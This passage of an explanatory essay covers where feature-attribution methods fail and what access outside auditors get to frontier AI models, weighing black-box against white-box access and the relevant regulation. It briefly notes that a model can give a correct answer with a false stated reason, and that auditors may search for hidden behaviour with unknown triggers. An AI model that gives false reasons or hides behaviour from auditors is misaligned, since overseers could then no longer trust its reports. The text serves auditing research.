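F and G give the same output whenever each feature is 0 or 1. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for F and (7/6, −1/6) for G. Occlusion and Shapley values give (1, 0) for both, because they evaluate the functions only at points where each feature is 0 or 1.

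Output-only methods can fail for other reasons. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network of a more common design that detects fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which is also the baseline. Replacing an oxygen atom with the baseline therefore changes nothing, so neither integrated gradients nor sampled Shapley values give the atom any credit. Access to the internals would not fix this, but a different baseline might.

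All of these networks have artificial weights. They prove that the errors can occur, but not how often they occur in trained networks.

### What outside auditors can see

Outside auditors often cannot choose which method to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access to leading models' internals, source code, training data and internal test results as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators sometimes see a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Pando* shows that relying on this reasoning is risky, because a model can give the right answer with a false reason.

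Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The case for deeper access is strongest when an auditor suspects hidden behaviour but doesn't know which inputs trigger it. The auditor can then use gradients to find which parts of an input are worth changing.

Developers have reasons to refuse access to a model's internals. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and competitors could benefit from details of its design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* supports a weaker requirement. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that this avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Black-box tests also show how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle which situations call for stronger access.

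The rules also leave open how much access evaluators should get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make such terms more precise, from queries with minimal information about the model to full white-box access with comprehensive information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 US House bill with "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, and an October 2026 Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such reviews the public should see.

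*Pando* suggests that more queries can sometimes make up for a lack of access to a model's internals. A developer worried about leaks could therefore start by giving auditors a larger query budget and access to probabilities. The developer could also compute gradients for them without handing over the weights, a form of the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe.

Auditors would then have to trust the developer's calculations. For an image classifier that returns probabilities, they could check a few gradients by changing pixels slightly and watching the output. They could not do the same for a language model that accepts only text, because no word corresponds to a slightly changed embedding.
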